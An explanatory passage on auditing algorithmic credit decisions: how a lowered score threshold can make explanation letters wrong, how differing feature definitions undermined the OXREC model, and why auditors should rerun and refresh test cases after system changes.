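Even a small change can make an accurate letter wrong. Suppose the lender lowers its limit from 6 points to 5 and changes nothing else. The declined applicant's score and attributions stay the same, but with lower card use she would score 5.5 and still be refused. A letter telling her that card use of 75% or lower would have got her the loan would now be wrong.

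Changes in definitions are easy to overlook because the feature keeps its name. OXREC's developers counted people as employed if they had paid work for at least four hours a month, but the Dutch service also counted volunteering and looking after children. Definitions differed for 11 of the model's 13 features. An auditor should compare the definitions in use with those in the development file, even if the lender reports no changes.

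*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* recommends verifying the software after every change to an algorithm, validating the algorithms periodically, and reporting every six months on progress with the recommendations. A lender can automate part of this by rerunning the 177 audited cases whenever it changes the system. Some reasons should change after retraining, so the lender has to compare the new letters with the new model, not with the old letters. The auditor should also draw new cases each time, because a lender that knows the test cases could adjust its software until they pass.
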